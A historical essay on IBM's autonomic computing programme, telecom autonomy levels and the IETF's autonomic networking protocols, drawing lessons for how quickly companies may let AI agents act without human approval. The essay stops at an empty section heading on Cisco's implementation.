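# Why autonomic computing and self-driving networks advanced slowly, and what that implies for forecasts of AI agent adoption

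## What self-managing systems were meant to do

IBM began its autonomic computing programme in 2001 to build computer systems that run themselves. People would set the goals, and software would install, tune and repair the systems. Telecom companies and standards bodies later pursued the same goal for networks, under names such as autonomous or self-driving networks. Because this software acts on live systems that customers depend on, the engineers in every programme had to decide how much it could change without a person's approval. Companies that adopt AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, face the same decision, so the history of these programmes offers some evidence on how quickly such permission spreads. In telecoms it has spread slowly. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) reports that in a survey by TM Forum, the industry's association,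 21% of respondents were at Level 3 or above on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, up from 19% a year earlier.

### IBM's argument from complexity

Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, presented the idea of self-managing systems in a talk in March 2001 and explained it at length that October in a manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*. He thought the industry's success had made its systems hard to manage. Processors had become 10,000 times more powerful and communication a million times faster, and some operating environments contained more than 30 million lines of code. Companies were now connecting these systems to each other and to the internet, and somebody had to keep them all working.

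Horn forecast that demand for skilled staff would exceed supply, with some estimates of the worldwide need above 200 million workers. He thought hiring would not solve the problem, because interconnected systems need faster responses than any person can give, and tuning them involves more variables than any person can manage. He also acknowledged that engineers would have to make systems more complex inside to make them simpler for the people who run them.

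Horn's precedent was the telephone exchange, where human operators once connected calls by hand. The Bell System introduced automatic switching in the 1920s, which let it meet demand without running out of operators. Horn printed a chart of how many operators the United States would have needed with and without automatic switching. The comparison is good on labour but weaker as a guide to difficulty, because a telephone switch carries out a request that the caller has already specified by dialling, while software that repairs a data centre must first find out what is wrong.

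The word "autonomic" comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, temperature and digestion without conscious effort. Horn pointed out that a faster heartbeat with no matching change in breathing would be disastrous, and that self-managing storage would similarly bring little benefit if the computers using it remained unmanageable. The goal was therefore self-management across entire collections of machines from different makers, which required open standards that all the makers would follow. Horn admitted that optimising all the layers of such a system together was "not something we currently know how to do."

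He also distinguished the proposal from artificial intelligence. IBM wanted to automate the daily running of computers, and he wrote that this did not require machines that think like people.

Two of his IBM colleagues, Ganek and Corbi (2003), added the business case in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*. They cited estimates that companies spent a third to a half of their computing budgets on preventing crashes or recovering from them, and that operator error caused about 40% of outages. They blamed those errors on complexity and time pressure rather than poor training. Several of their figures came from market analysts, and IBM had products to sell, so the figures are better evidence of what customers heard than of what self-management would save. Still, the promise clearly included better reliability as well as lower wage costs, with software making fewer mistakes than tired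 people.

### The four aims

Horn listed eight characteristics of an autonomic system. IBM soon spoke mostly of four, and *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) gave the standard description of them.

A self-configuring system sets itself up. When someone adds a server, the server registers itself and its capabilities, and the other components adjust. At the time, merging two systems could take a team of experts months. A self-optimising system keeps looking for better settings. Large databases had hundreds of adjustable parameters, few people knew how to tune them, and a change that helped one part could harm another.

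A self-healing system detects, diagnoses and repairs faults in its own hardware and software, work that could take programmers weeks. A self-protecting system defends itself against attacks and against cascading failures, in which one fault sets off the next until much of the system is down. It uses early warnings to act before the damage spreads.

Kephart and Chess expected different product teams to build these abilities separately at first, and the boundaries between them to blur later. Thirteen years after Horn's talk, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on autonomic networking. The group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* announcement, still defined the term by the same four properties.

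### One fault, step by step

Kephart and Chess's design pairs each managed element, such as a server, a printer or a database, with an autonomic manager, the software that watches and adjusts it. The manager repeats a control loop of four steps, all of which draw on a shared store of knowledge about how the system fits together, what went wrong before, and which policies the administrators have set.

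Suppose that more customers arrive at an online shop than its server can handle, and the server starts to freeze for several seconds at a time. Ganek and Corbi described a very similar case, and it fits the loop like this:

1. Monitor. Through sensors, the manager collects response times, memory use and the count of failed transactions.
2. Analyse. It compares these readings with records of earlier faults and finds a match. The last time this pattern appeared, the server's cache, the fast memory that holds frequently used data, was too small.
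3. Plan. It selects a change that the administrators' policies allow. It could enlarge the cache, or send some of the customers to a second server.
4. Execute. Through effectors, the software controls that alter settings, it enlarges the cache while the server keeps running.

Then the loop starts again, and the next readings show whether the freezing has stopped. If the diagnosis was wrong, the manager must be able to undo the change. Kephart and Chess illustrated this with an accounting system upgrade that installs five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system immediately returns to the old version. A diagnostic component then searches the log files to identify which of the three modules caused the fault and sends a report to a human developer, who still has to fix the bug.

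### Open and closed loops

In an open loop, the software stops after the third step. It recommends a larger cache, and nothing happens until an administrator approves. In a closed loop it enlarges the cache itself, and the administrator learns of the change from a report, as in Ganek and Corbi's example. A change to a live system that no person has approved is an unattended action. (Control engineers often use the same two terms for something else, namely whether a controller receives feedback about its own effects. In discussions of autonomous networks, closing the loop usually means letting the software carry out its decisions.)

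Open loops are safer in one respect, because a person can catch a bad diagnosis before it does harm. But the server keeps freezing until that person responds, and a company with ten times as many faults needs roughly ten times as many approvals. A system that always waits for permission saves some work on diagnosis, but it doesn't solve the shortage of staff or the slowness of human reactions, so both of Horn's arguments depend on closing the loop.

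IBM researchers Kephart and Chess did not expect customers to hand over decisions quickly. They thought automated functions would first collect information, then suggest courses of action, and make lower-level decisions only as the technology improved and, in their words, "our faith in them grows".

IBM turned this path into a five-stage maturity scale, which Ganek and Corbi set out: basic, managed, predictive, adaptive and autonomic. At the basic stage, staff look after each component separately. At the managed stage, software gathers information onto fewer screens, but staff still analyze it and act on it. At the predictive stage, the software recommends actions and staff approve them. At the adaptive stage, the software acts on its own findings, and staff check the results against agreed levels of service. At the autonomic stage, business policies govern the whole operation. The scale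 covered a company's computing department as well as its machines, with separate entries for the skills, tools and working methods each stage would require.

### Goals in place of instructions

A closed loop needs a goal, which telecom engineers call the intent. An intent describes what the network should achieve, and the software works out how. For example, a hospital might ask for a video link between two sites that never falls below a certain quality. The engineer specifies that quality, and the software chooses a route, reserves capacity and sets priorities, which the engineer would otherwise do on one device after another. The software also revises these settings when conditions change.

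Horn had imagined much the same for whole businesses, with owners telling their systems in plain language to watch competitors and adjust prices. Network engineers made the idea more precise. *Concepts and background*, part of a specification from 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, defines intent handling as translating a goal from an operator or customer into detailed operations and reporting whether the network has met it. The need to report results limits which goals can be used as intents. Webb and Bushaus (2024), in *Autonomous networks*, a benchmark report for TM Forum, say intents must rest on data that the operator can observe and measure. An operator would therefore have to decide how to measure happiness before using "keep customers happy" as an intent.

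Kephart and Chess recognized from the start that self-managing systems would reduce human error in daily operation but greatly magnify the consequences of any error people made in specifying goals. Such errors would also be hard to trace, they wrote, because a policy affects the system only indirectly. They wanted engineers to help people state goals correctly and to build systems that behave reasonably when the goals are wrong.

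### The levels of autonomy

The usual measure of network autonomy today is TM Forum's scale of levels, which is structured like the one for self-driving cars. It divides the work into five tasks and records who or what does each. Awareness, analysis, decision and execution correspond closely to the four steps of IBM's loop, and the fifth task is handling intent. The table follows TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024).

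| Level | Name | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 | Partial | Software | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 | Conditional | Software | Software | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 | High | Software | Software | Software | Software | Shared |
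| 5 | Full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

A person still sets the goal at Level 4. The software may help translate that goal into technical requirements, and then decides and acts by itself. Telecoms Tech News nevertheless warns against imagining a network with no operations team. TM Forum applies Levels 1 to 4 only to selected scenarios, such as handling faults in the radio network, and reserves "all scenarios" for Level 5. So an operator can truthfully announce Level 4 for one job while its staff do most others the old way.

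Who sets the goal at Level 5 is less clear. Telecoms Tech News interprets Level 5 to mean that the system sets its own intents. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* has nearly the same table, but 3GPP defines intent handling as translating somebody else's goal, so under that definition a Level 5 network could still serve aims that people chose. That reading seems more sensible for a commercial network. 3GPP adds that at every level, a decision reviewed by a person overrides the software's decision if the two conflict.

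At each higher level of TM Forum's scale, software takes on more of the judgement and covers more of the network. TM Forum allows closed loops, in which software acts unattended, as low as Level 2, for particular pieces of equipment and under fixed rules that people wrote beforehand, where the possible damage is small. At Level 3, the software can adjust itself to changing conditions within certain parts of the network, using policies that people can reprogram. Level 4 requires decisions across several parts of the network at once, based on prediction and continuous learning.

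The definitions have also changed. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019), which introduced the six levels, left analysis at Level 2 entirely to people and described Level 3 as requiring closed loops based on intent. By 2024, people and software shared the analysis at Level 2, and the description of Level 3 included programmable policies but no longer mentioned intent. These changes are modest, but a Level 3 grade from 2019 is not quite equivalent to one from 2024.

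### The programmes by date

- 2001: IBM. Ganek and Corbi date Horn's talk, to the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard, to 8 March, and Kephart and Chess place the manifesto in mid-October.
- 2008: self-organising mobile networks, which set and tune some of their own radio parameters. The first requirements, 3GPP's *Telecommunication Management; Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements* (2008), carry the date December 2008. That month 3GPP also froze the set of standards they belong to, Release 8, according to a presentation by 3GPP (2012).
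- 2014: the IETF's working group on autonomic networking, known as ANIMA. Its official history, the IETF's *Autonomic Networking Integrated Model and Approach (anima)* page, gives 3 November as the day the charter won approval.
- 2017: the zero-touch group at the European standards institute ETSI. "Zero-touch" is the industry's term for setting up, running or repairing a service with no manual step. ETSI (2017) announced the group on 13 December with the goal of automating all operational tasks, "ideally with 100% automation", and ETSI (2018) reported that it first met on 10–12 January.
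- 2019: TM Forum's autonomy levels, in the white paper that TM Forum published on 15 May with contributors from Huawei, China Mobile, Orange, BT, Ericsson and Telstra.

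## IBM's autonomic computing programme

IBM put considerable effort into Horn's idea. As many as 75,000 copies of his manifesto went out to customers, journalists and researchers, according to *Autonomic Attributes and the Grand Challenge* (2004), a book chapter on the programme. About 100 researchers across IBM worked on self-managing systems, and the company supported a combined total of roughly 100 years of work by university professors.

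Engineers had already spent decades making individual databases, servers and storage systems easier to run. *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) explained that the new problem was making these products work together. An online shop's database, web servers and storage each had their own settings and measures of good performance, and administrators had no common way to state goals for the whole shop. The most developed answer from IBM's laboratories was the utility function, a tool from economics that assigns each possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is.

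### Management by utility function

Administrators who set a goal, such as a response within two seconds, don't have to write detailed rules. But Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues pointed out in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* that goals divide outcomes only into acceptable and unacceptable, so they give software no basis for improving on an outcome that is already acceptable.

Goals also don't determine how to divide servers between two competing applications when several divisions would meet both applications' targets. *Unity*, by Chess, Segal and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example in which one application serves an automated process that needs only the minimum speed, while the other serves people shopping on the web. The owner would want any spare capacity to go to the shoppers. A utility function can express that preference by assigning a higher value to faster service for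 them.

The method has three steps:

1. State the value. For each application, the owner supplies a function U(S, D), the value of providing service level S when demand is D. The service level might be the average response time. A customer contract often supplies the numbers, since it sets payments for good service and penalties for bad.
2. Model the service. The owner cares about response times, but the software can change only servers and settings. Each application therefore needs a model, S(C, R, D), which predicts the service level from the control settings C, the resources R and the demand. Substituting the model into the value function gives the value of the resources themselves: Û(R) = max U(S(C, R, D′), D′), where D′ is the forecast demand and the maximum is over all possible settings C.
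3. Allocate. The software divides the available resources so that the sum of Û over all the applications is as large as possible.

IBM's researchers split this work between two kinds of program. Each application has a manager, which adjusts the application's settings within seconds and calculates Û. A single resource arbiter collects these figures and moves servers between applications, typically every few minutes. The arbiter needs no information about how any application works, so a company can add a new application without rewriting the arbiter. However, without that information, the arbiter cannot check the figures it receives.

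### How a modelling error becomes a wrong action

Suppose a data centre has four servers and two applications, each of which needs at least one server. The manager of application A predicts that A will earn 60 with one server, 90 with two and 100 with three. The figures for B are 50, 70 and 80. Giving each application two servers produces the highest predicted total, 160.

Now suppose the model is wrong about one number, and A really earns 65 with two servers. Errors like this are easy to make when response times get much worse past a certain level of demand.

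| Servers for A | Servers for B | Predicted total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 60 + 80 = 140 | 140 |
| 2 | 2 | 90 + 70 = 160 | 65 + 70 = 135 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 + 50 = 150 | 150 |

The arbiter still chooses two servers each and gets 135, the worst result of the three, when three for A and one for B would have earned 150. In a closed loop, nobody checks the wrong number before the arbiter acts on the live servers. An approval step would help only if the administrator had an independent reason to doubt the 90, because two each is clearly the right choice on the predicted figures.

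The model could have overstated A's earnings with two servers by up to 10 without doing harm, because two servers each is still the best split as long as A really earns at least 80. Each further point of error lowers earnings by a point. A company therefore doesn't need a perfect model before it closes the control loop, but it does need to know roughly how wrong the model can be.

The software can also account for uncertainty. Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues at the University of Toronto and IBM studied how to allocate resources when information about utility is imprecise. They used regret-based optimisation, which in its usual form picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best option available. Suppose A is known only to earn between 65 and 90 with two servers. Splitting the servers evenly could then earn 15 less than the best choice, while giving A three could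 earn at most 10 less. The cautious choice is therefore three and one, even though it gives up 10 if the original forecast was right.

### Unity

Chess and colleagues at IBM tried the method in Unity, a prototype data centre they described in 2004. Unity consisted of separate programs that managed themselves and communicated only through published interfaces. A new component started with little more than a description of its job and the address of a registry, where it looked up the other components it needed. The researchers called this self-assembly, and compared their ultimate aim to throwing a box of parts into the air and having them land as a motorcycle. They admitted that the current version "cheats", because one component, the arbiter, started most of the others.

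For self-healing, the team concentrated on one component, the store that held the administrators' policies. Unity kept several synchronised copies on different machines, and a monitoring program checked that each was responding. When a copy failed, the arbiter transferred its duties to a surviving copy, then started a replacement on a machine where no copy had already failed. This worked best for single failures. It could not reliably handle a network split into disconnected parts, and in rare cases the copies could lose synchronisation.

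The main experiment tested self-optimisation. In *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing*, Tesauro, Chess and colleagues (2004) had two applications share three servers. One simulated a share-trading website, and its utility fell steeply from 1,000 to zero as the average response time rose past about 30 milliseconds. The other ran long background jobs, and its utility was 200 with one server, 300 with two and 350 with three.

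At first the website needed only one server. When its traffic rose, the arbiter assigned it a second. Traffic then climbed so high that even three servers could not keep responses fast enough to have any value, so the arbiter moved all the website's servers to the background work. Once traffic fell, the arbiter returned all three to the website, then gradually removed them as the website needed them less.

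Slow service was worth nothing under that utility function, so taking every server from a website at its busiest moment was the correct decision. Most owners of a trading site would probably be horrified, because they would want slow service to count for more than no service. A careful designer could write that preference into the function, but only after thinking of the case. Kephart and Chess had warned a year earlier about the consequences of errors in stating goals.

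The run lasted under ten minutes, and Tesauro and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed division of the servers. It therefore shows that the mechanism works on a small scale, but not how much money it would save. Two simplifications also made the problem easier. The arbiter took no account of the overhead of moving a server, which in practice may have to finish its current work and install new software first. The researchers had also built the website's performance model by hand. They measured response times at several levels of demand with one, two and three servers, for 15 minutes at each point, and interpolated between the measurements.

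That approach would not work in a real data centre, as Walsh and colleagues acknowledged. There are too many combinations of applications, customer classes and machine types to measure in advance, so the software would have to learn its models while running. *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems* (Tesauro, Das and colleagues, 2005) compared two ways of estimating what a server is worth: a mathematical model of queues, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. The paper also mentioned that companies traditionally bought far more capacity than they usually needed, which costs money but requires no model.

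Learning on a live system is difficult. Software learns fastest by trying things out, but Kephart noted in 2005 that customers expect a system to work well from the start. A learning program could handle perhaps one or two dozen of a large database's hundreds of settings, and choosing the right ones was also hard. When several programs learn at once, each changes the conditions that the others are learning about, so their behaviour may never stabilise.

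### From prototype to product

IBM sold self-managing features, especially in its DB2 database. Lohman (2004), in *A DB2 That Manages Itself?*, listed an index adviser, a configuration adviser and a health adviser among the existing features. The next version would add a design adviser and automatic collection of statistics. Most of these features, as their names suggest, recommended changes to an administrator and were therefore open loops. Collecting statistics is easier to leave to software because it doesn't change the customer's data.

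Two further DB2 features, the learning optimiser and self-tuning memory, changed more central parts of the system. To run a query, a database estimates how many rows each step will produce and chooses the plan that appears to need the fewest resources. The learning optimiser compared those estimates with the actual counts and used the differences to correct later estimates, which directly addresses the kind of modelling error in the four-server example. Self-tuning memory moved memory between the database's caches and working areas as the workload changed. In both cases one company controlled the model, the settings and the database, and a bad decision would usually slow some queries down rather than destroy anything. Unity's method had to work across separate products, which proved much harder even within IBM.

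The company chose two products for it. WebSphere Extended Deployment distributed customers' requests among the servers that an application already had. Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator moved servers between applications and installed the software they needed. Their roles appear to match those of Unity's application manager and resource arbiter, but Das, Kephart and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Commercialization of Utility-based Resource Allocation* that the two products had fundamentally different kinds of objective.

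*Experience with Collaborating Managers* (Whalley, Tantawi and colleagues, 2006) describes what WebSphere and Tivoli each optimised. WebSphere compared the response time of each class of requests with its target, weighted the result by importance, and aimed to improve whichever class was doing worst. Tivoli aimed to minimise the probability that any application would break its service agreement. Unity, unlike both, had maximised total value. The difference matters because a system that always helps the worst-off class may assign a server to a minor application when a profitable one would gain more from it.

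The engineers solved this with a plug-in that estimated how likely the application was to miss its target with each possible number of servers. Tivoli used these estimates to decide on server moves every 30 seconds. This was a reasonable compromise, but it used a pass-or-fail measure where Unity's designers had wanted a measure of value.

Kephart (2011), in *The Utility of Utility*, illustrated the difference with example messages between the products. In the "clean new way", one product requested an estimate of how valuable a given number of servers would be. In the "confusing old way", it requested an estimate of how often the other product would exceed its response-time goal, and the other returned a requirement for 300 million processor cycles per second. Kephart explained that even the clean way had been less simple than it looked, because the products' release schedules did not match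 and the team had to change the products step by step.

Das and colleagues reported that their experiment with the two products showed the approach was commercially viable. The experiment shows that the technique could work outside the laboratory. But the same company owned both products and employed the method's inventors, and the integration still required changes to each product's internal calculations. A customer with equipment from five makers could not have asked for such changes. Whalley and colleagues expected gradual adoption because customers would not discard working systems for self-managing ones.

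The researchers also applied utility functions to electricity use. In one experiment, software moved work onto fewer servers and switched off the idle ones, which cut power use by up to 65% without breaking service agreements. In another, it adjusted the fans that cooled a data centre and saved 10 to 12% of the energy. These substantial savings are experimental results, not averages across customers.

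The cooling work also included a badly stated goal. The first version of the function gave zero value to any state in which at least one temperature sensor exceeded the limit. One hot sensor out of ten therefore counted as badly as ten out of ten, although, as Kephart remarked, most administrators would much prefer one. The researchers found the flaw by checking the function against simple cases that any administrator could judge, and they replaced the sharp limit with a gradual penalty. An error in a function with dozens of variables would be harder to spot.

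### What administrators needed

Kephart and his colleagues knew that people would find utility functions hard to write. Chess and colleagues thought that a typical user should probably not have to draw a utility curve, and they wanted tools that would let administrators explore what a policy would do before it took effect. A team at IBM's Almaden laboratory watched administrators at work.

Policies looked much less tidy in practice than in theory. A company might have a rule to update its operating systems every four months, but Kephart reported in 2005 that an administrator might postpone an update because it could conflict with other software or because the system was too busy to shut down. People developed their policies by trying them, meeting exceptions and revising them. An unattended system would need either to be given every exception in advance or to recognise new ones.

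The tools of the time covered little of this work. *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004) quotes one administrator as saying that no single tool "could do 10% of what I do today". The comment was about ordinary administration tools, but it suggests how much informal judgement self-managing software would have had to replace.

### The 2011 audit

In June 2011, Kephart reviewed the field's first decade in a keynote at the International Conference on Autonomic Computing, which he had helped to found. He counted over 8,000 papers, over 200 patents and nearly 200 conferences or workshops that invited work on the subject, and declared the field "alive and well".

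But he also listed many gaps. Researchers had built few prototypes of whole systems that combined several of the four aims. They understood how to control a single component and had made progress with groups of servers, but they did not understand well how several control loops affect one another, a problem that mobile network engineers would also meet later. In his own group's work on power, one program managed performance while another saved electricity, and the system could behave unexpectedly when the two did not communicate.

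Benchmarks had "(mostly) stagnated". The computer scientist David Patterson had warned early on that standard tests drive innovation, and that nearly all the existing tests measured speed. Researchers could use those tests for self-optimisation, but they had almost none for self-healing, self-configuration and self-protection, which also attracted less research. A seller would struggle to persuade a cautious customer to let software repair a live system when no accepted test measured how well it did so.

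Research on how people interact with self-managing systems had never been common, and Kephart judged that it "became extinct in 2006". That date is a little too precise, because he worked from roughly the 1,000 most-cited papers in Google Scholar and could have missed less prominent studies. Even so, the field had largely stopped studying the administrators who would have to permit these systems to act on their own. As a result, little of the programme's research can show whether administrators refused to close the loop out of distrust or never had a product worth trusting.

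In 2002 IBM set up an advisory board of eight academics and five industry experts, who asked for more work on self-healing, self-protection and human interaction, and for prototypes of whole systems. Kephart asked for nearly the same things nine years later. A likely reason the requests were repeated is that academic careers reward work one person can finish and publish, such as a better method for allocating servers, and a whole data centre of cooperating products is too large a project for a conference paper.

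Simon Dobson, who had helped to chair the same conference, and his colleagues had been blunter in *Fulfilling the vision of autonomic computing* (2010). They praised many achievements but judged that the original vision "remains unfulfilled". They called for a comprehensive approach to systems engineering, in which the separate solutions would be designed as parts of one working system. Their diagnosis fits the history of the two IBM products, whose parts each worked alone but were hard to join.

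### The labour shortage that did not arrive

IBM had argued that the programme was necessary. Horn estimated that a world with a billion people online, which he thought possible within a decade, would need more than 200 million IT workers. The internet passed a billion users around 2005, and the industry kept growing without anywhere near that many workers. Kephart's warning in 2005 that even the most skilled professionals might be unable to administer their systems "within a few years" also proved too pessimistic.

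The estimate assumed that the work would go on in the old way, so better tools could have prevented the shortage. The self-managing features inside individual products presumably helped, but whole-system self-management can't have contributed much, since hardly anyone had built it. The programme had not anticipated that companies would hand their computing over to cloud providers, a development Kephart pointed to in his 2011 keynote. Fewer companies then had to manage complex systems themselves, and some of the providers kept their own systems highly uniform.

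Customers were under less pressure to adopt closed-loop systems than IBM had expected, because they could buy spare capacity, take advice from software while making the decisions themselves, or pay someone else to run the machines. The programme's slow progress is therefore evidence of both how difficult self-management was and how many alternatives customers had.

### After 2011

The conference continued, but its subject shifted. USENIX (2013), the computing association that published its papers, reported that the committee accepted 16 of 73 main-track submissions as full papers for the 2013 meeting. These papers dealt with data centres, clouds, mobile systems and software-controlled networks. *Proceedings of ICAC ’13* (USENIX, 2013) lists Kephart as general chair and staff from VMware and HP among the other organisers. Special tracks covered the management of big data and the "self-aware"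 internet of things. In 2020 the conference merged with another on self-organising systems, and the combined event kept "autonomic computing" in its name.

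## The IETF's protocols for autonomic networks

IBM had found it hard to make two of its own products manage servers together. The IETF took on networks whose routers come from competing manufacturers, so its engineers set out to standardise the messages that self-managing devices would exchange. In 2015 the IETF's research counterpart, the Internet Research Task Force, published the groundwork in two documents in the Request for Comments (RFC) series, where the IETF publishes its standards. *Autonomic Networking: Definitions and Design Goals* (RFC 7575) defined the aims, and *General Gap Analysis for Autonomic Networking* (RFC 7576) compared traditional networks with autonomic ones. The ANIMA working group, which the IETF had set up in 2014, listed both as background reading in its meeting slides.

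Carpenter (2021), in *GeneRic Autonomic Signaling Protocol (GRASP)*, described the goal as "plug and play for the ISP". An internet service provider would connect a new router, and the router would configure itself. But in *A Reference Model for Autonomic Networking*, Behringer, Carpenter and colleagues expected most networks to combine some self-managing functions with traditional management, and they wanted a first phase simple enough to build.

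The IETF's design gives every participating router the same base layer, the Autonomic Networking Infrastructure (ANI), which lets it join the network, communicate securely and find other routers. Programs called autonomic service agents run on top and manage the network. An agent in this sense is an ordinary program written for one job, such as handing out addresses. These agents would negotiate directly with each other, whereas IBM's Unity prototype had relied on a central arbiter to divide up the servers.

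### Why a new router is hard to reach

Engineers usually manage a network through the network itself. Eckert, Behringer and Bjarnason, in *An Autonomic Control Plane (ACP)*, describe how this forces engineers to configure the devices nearest a central controller first and work outwards, because they cannot securely reach a device until every device on the way to it works.

A wrong setting can also lock out the engineer who made it. Eckert and colleagues cite a US Federal Communications Commission report on an outage in which engineers realised almost at once that they had misdiagnosed the fault. They could not restore the link because their tools depended on the paths they had just disabled. Operators can guard against this with a second, physically separate management network, or they can send someone to the site to plug a cable into the device, but both options are expensive.

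Automation makes this problem worse because a control loop must be able to undo a bad change, and software that alters a network's routes may cut its own connection to the routers it has just altered.

### How the router proves its identity

An operator may have a router shipped straight from a warehouse to a remote site, where a technician only connects the cables. *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)* (Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues) specifies how such a router joins the network.

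At the factory, the manufacturer installed a certificate, a signed digital document that identifies the device. That is enough to show what the router is, but it doesn't show which network the router belongs to. An attacker who made contact first could take it over. Pritikin and colleagues compare the router to a newly hatched duckling, which follows whatever looks like its mother and may end up following a hungry wolf. BRSKI therefore makes each side check the other:

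1. Discover. The router looks for neighbours on its cables and finds one that already belongs to a network. This neighbour acts as a proxy. It relays the router's messages to the operator's registrar, the server that admits new devices, and gives the router very little other access.
2. Identify. The router presents its factory certificate, and the registrar decides whether the operator owns this device and wants it.
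3. Request to join. The registrar obtains a voucher from a signing service that the router's manufacturer runs. The voucher is a signed statement of which registrar this particular router should trust.
4. Imprint. The router checks the voucher and stores the network's root certificate, with which it can verify the registrar. If the voucher is bad, the router goes back to the first step and tries another neighbour.
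5. Enrol. The router receives a certificate from its new network, which includes the network's name and an address for the router.

The process can take minutes, and nobody has to approve the individual device. According to Carpenter, the only human step is to create the registrar.

The manufacturer keeps a role after the sale. Someone who buys the router second-hand can enrol it this way only if the manufacturer authorises the transfer. In a network with equipment from five makers, the registrar may have to deal with five signing services, unless the makers authorise a shared one. If one of those makers goes out of business, the operator may be unable to enrol its spare routers from that maker this way.

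### A second network on the same cables

The new certificate lets the router join the Autonomic Control Plane, a private management network that shares cables with the customers' traffic. The router first creates a virtual router inside itself, with a separate routing table and the address from the certificate. It then contacts each neighbour, checks that the neighbour's certificate comes from the same network, and builds an encrypted tunnel to every neighbour that passes. If a check fails, the router keeps trying, but less often. A lightweight routing protocol then finds paths across the tunnels.

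These steps don't appear in the router's ordinary configuration, so staff can't break the management network by editing it. If an engineer enters a wrong route or firewall rule, customers may lose service, but the engineer can still reach the router through the tunnels and reverse the mistake. Eckert and colleagues call the control plane "indestructible" against most such changes. Even wrongly connected cables should not break it, as long as some physical path between the routers remains.

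Eric Rescorla, a security specialist, pointed out a weakness in the design in his August 2018 ballot comments on a draft of the IETF's *An Autonomic Control Plane (ACP)*. All members trust each other as a group, so an attacker who takes over one router compromises the entire system. He also rejected the draft's claim that the control plane needed no configuration to be secure, because someone must still configure the network's name and the authority whose certificates it accepts.

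### Negotiating for addresses

Once the router is on the management network, its agents need a common language. *GeneRic Autonomic Signaling Protocol (GRASP)* (Bormann, Carpenter and Liu, 2021) defines one that lets agents find each other, copy information and negotiate. Each negotiation concerns an "objective", a named setting with a value. One agent requests a value, the other makes an offer, and they continue until they agree or one stops. GRASP carries the offers, but the agents' programmers must decide what counts as a good one.

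*Autonomic IPv6 Edge Prefix Management in Large-Scale Networks*, by Jiang, Du and colleagues, tests the design on a realistic task, managing internet addresses. Operators hand out addresses in blocks called prefixes. An address in IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, has 128 bits. The length of a prefix is the number of leading bits that all addresses in the block share, so a shorter prefix means a bigger block.

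In one example, a mobile operator assigns prefix length 34 to the gateways at the top of the network, 44 to those in the middle and 56 to those at cell sites. A block of length 34 contains 2^(44−34), or 1,024, blocks of length 44, and each of those contains 2^(56−44), or 4,096, blocks of length 56. People mostly plan such schemes by hand, and the plans are rigid, so a request for addresses fails when the configured block is full. With agents, administrators would ideally specify one prefix for the whole network and one default length for each role.

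Suppose a cell-site gateway has used up its addresses. Its agent sends out a discovery message, chooses a device that answers, probably the first, and requests a block of addresses with a prefix length of 56. The other device's agent can offer that or a smaller block, and the gateway's agent may accept or decline. If the second device has no addresses left, it can request more from the device above it, and meanwhile it sends a message that keeps the gateway's agent from timing out. When the two agree, the second device removes the block from its pool and the gateway adds it to its own.

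The transfer is unattended but fairly harmless. Jiang and colleagues were more concerned that routing tables would gradually grow, because if sites pick up small blocks from all over the address space, routers elsewhere need a separate entry for each block. How much this matters depends on how the agents choose blocks, which the example leaves to whoever writes the agents. The example also leaves open when an agent should stop negotiating and how the routing system learns about a new block. When the working group standardised how agents communicate, it postponed much of the question of how they should make decisions.

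Little software was available for trying this out. Carpenter described a GRASP prototype, written in about 2,400 lines of Python, and several "toy" agents, one of which modelled prefix assignment.

### Four years in the queue

The last draft of GRASP is dated July 2017 in the IETF's record (Bormann, Carpenter and Liu, 2017). The IETF published the standard in May 2021, and its opening sections differ from the draft's only in wording and layout.

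Other documents delayed GRASP's publication. The IETF holds back a finished standard until the documents it depends on are also ready, and GRASP depended on the control plane for its security. The RFC Editor's *cluster info* page lists both in one publication cluster, with BRSKI, the address example and several others. GRASP also used CDDL, a notation for describing data formats, which was in the same cluster. *Comments needed* (2017), a message sent to the group in March, described CDDL as still far from publication. But CDDL became an RFC well before GRASP did, so the later part of the delay came from the control plane.

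Rescorla reviewed the 2018 draft of the control plane and found it "extremely hard to follow". He also thought it left too much of the security unspecified. Two routers could both follow the draft and still fail to connect if, for example, each supported only an encryption method the other lacked. This was a serious defect in a protocol meant to connect equipment from different makers without human help.

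Minutes from November 2018 mention two serious objections to the draft (IETF, 2018). A year later, *Minutes IETF106* recorded that objections were still holding up several of the group's key documents (Hecker and Richardson, 2019). In June 2020 Carpenter, who had edited GRASP, wrote that he was "about a millimetre away" from proposing to take GRASP back and "amputate" its dependency on the control plane, and that he wished he had done so a year earlier. Williams (2020) quoted the message in *towards using of MUST-/SHOULD+/SHOULD- in draft-ietf-autonomic-control-plane-24*, an email discussion about the wording of technical requirements.

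The last reviewers withdrew their objections in October 2020. At the group's meeting in November, its co-chair Sheng Jiang called the control plane the final document of a first stage that had begun in 2014, and said he hoped the protocols would now reach real networks (Dang, 2021, *Minutes IETF109*). In December, Alissa Cooper, who was reviewing a programming interface for GRASP, suggested that engineers first gain more experience with implementations and test whether they worked together (IETF, 2021, *GeneRic Autonomic Signaling Protocol Application Program Interface (GRASP API)*, document history).

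The reviewers had good reason to be careful, since a flaw in the control plane could let an attacker take over every router in a network. The delay may have made some manufacturers less interested in the group's work, but it did not prevent them from building the system. The drafts were public throughout, and Cisco went ahead with it before the standards were finished.

### Cisco's version and the missing routers

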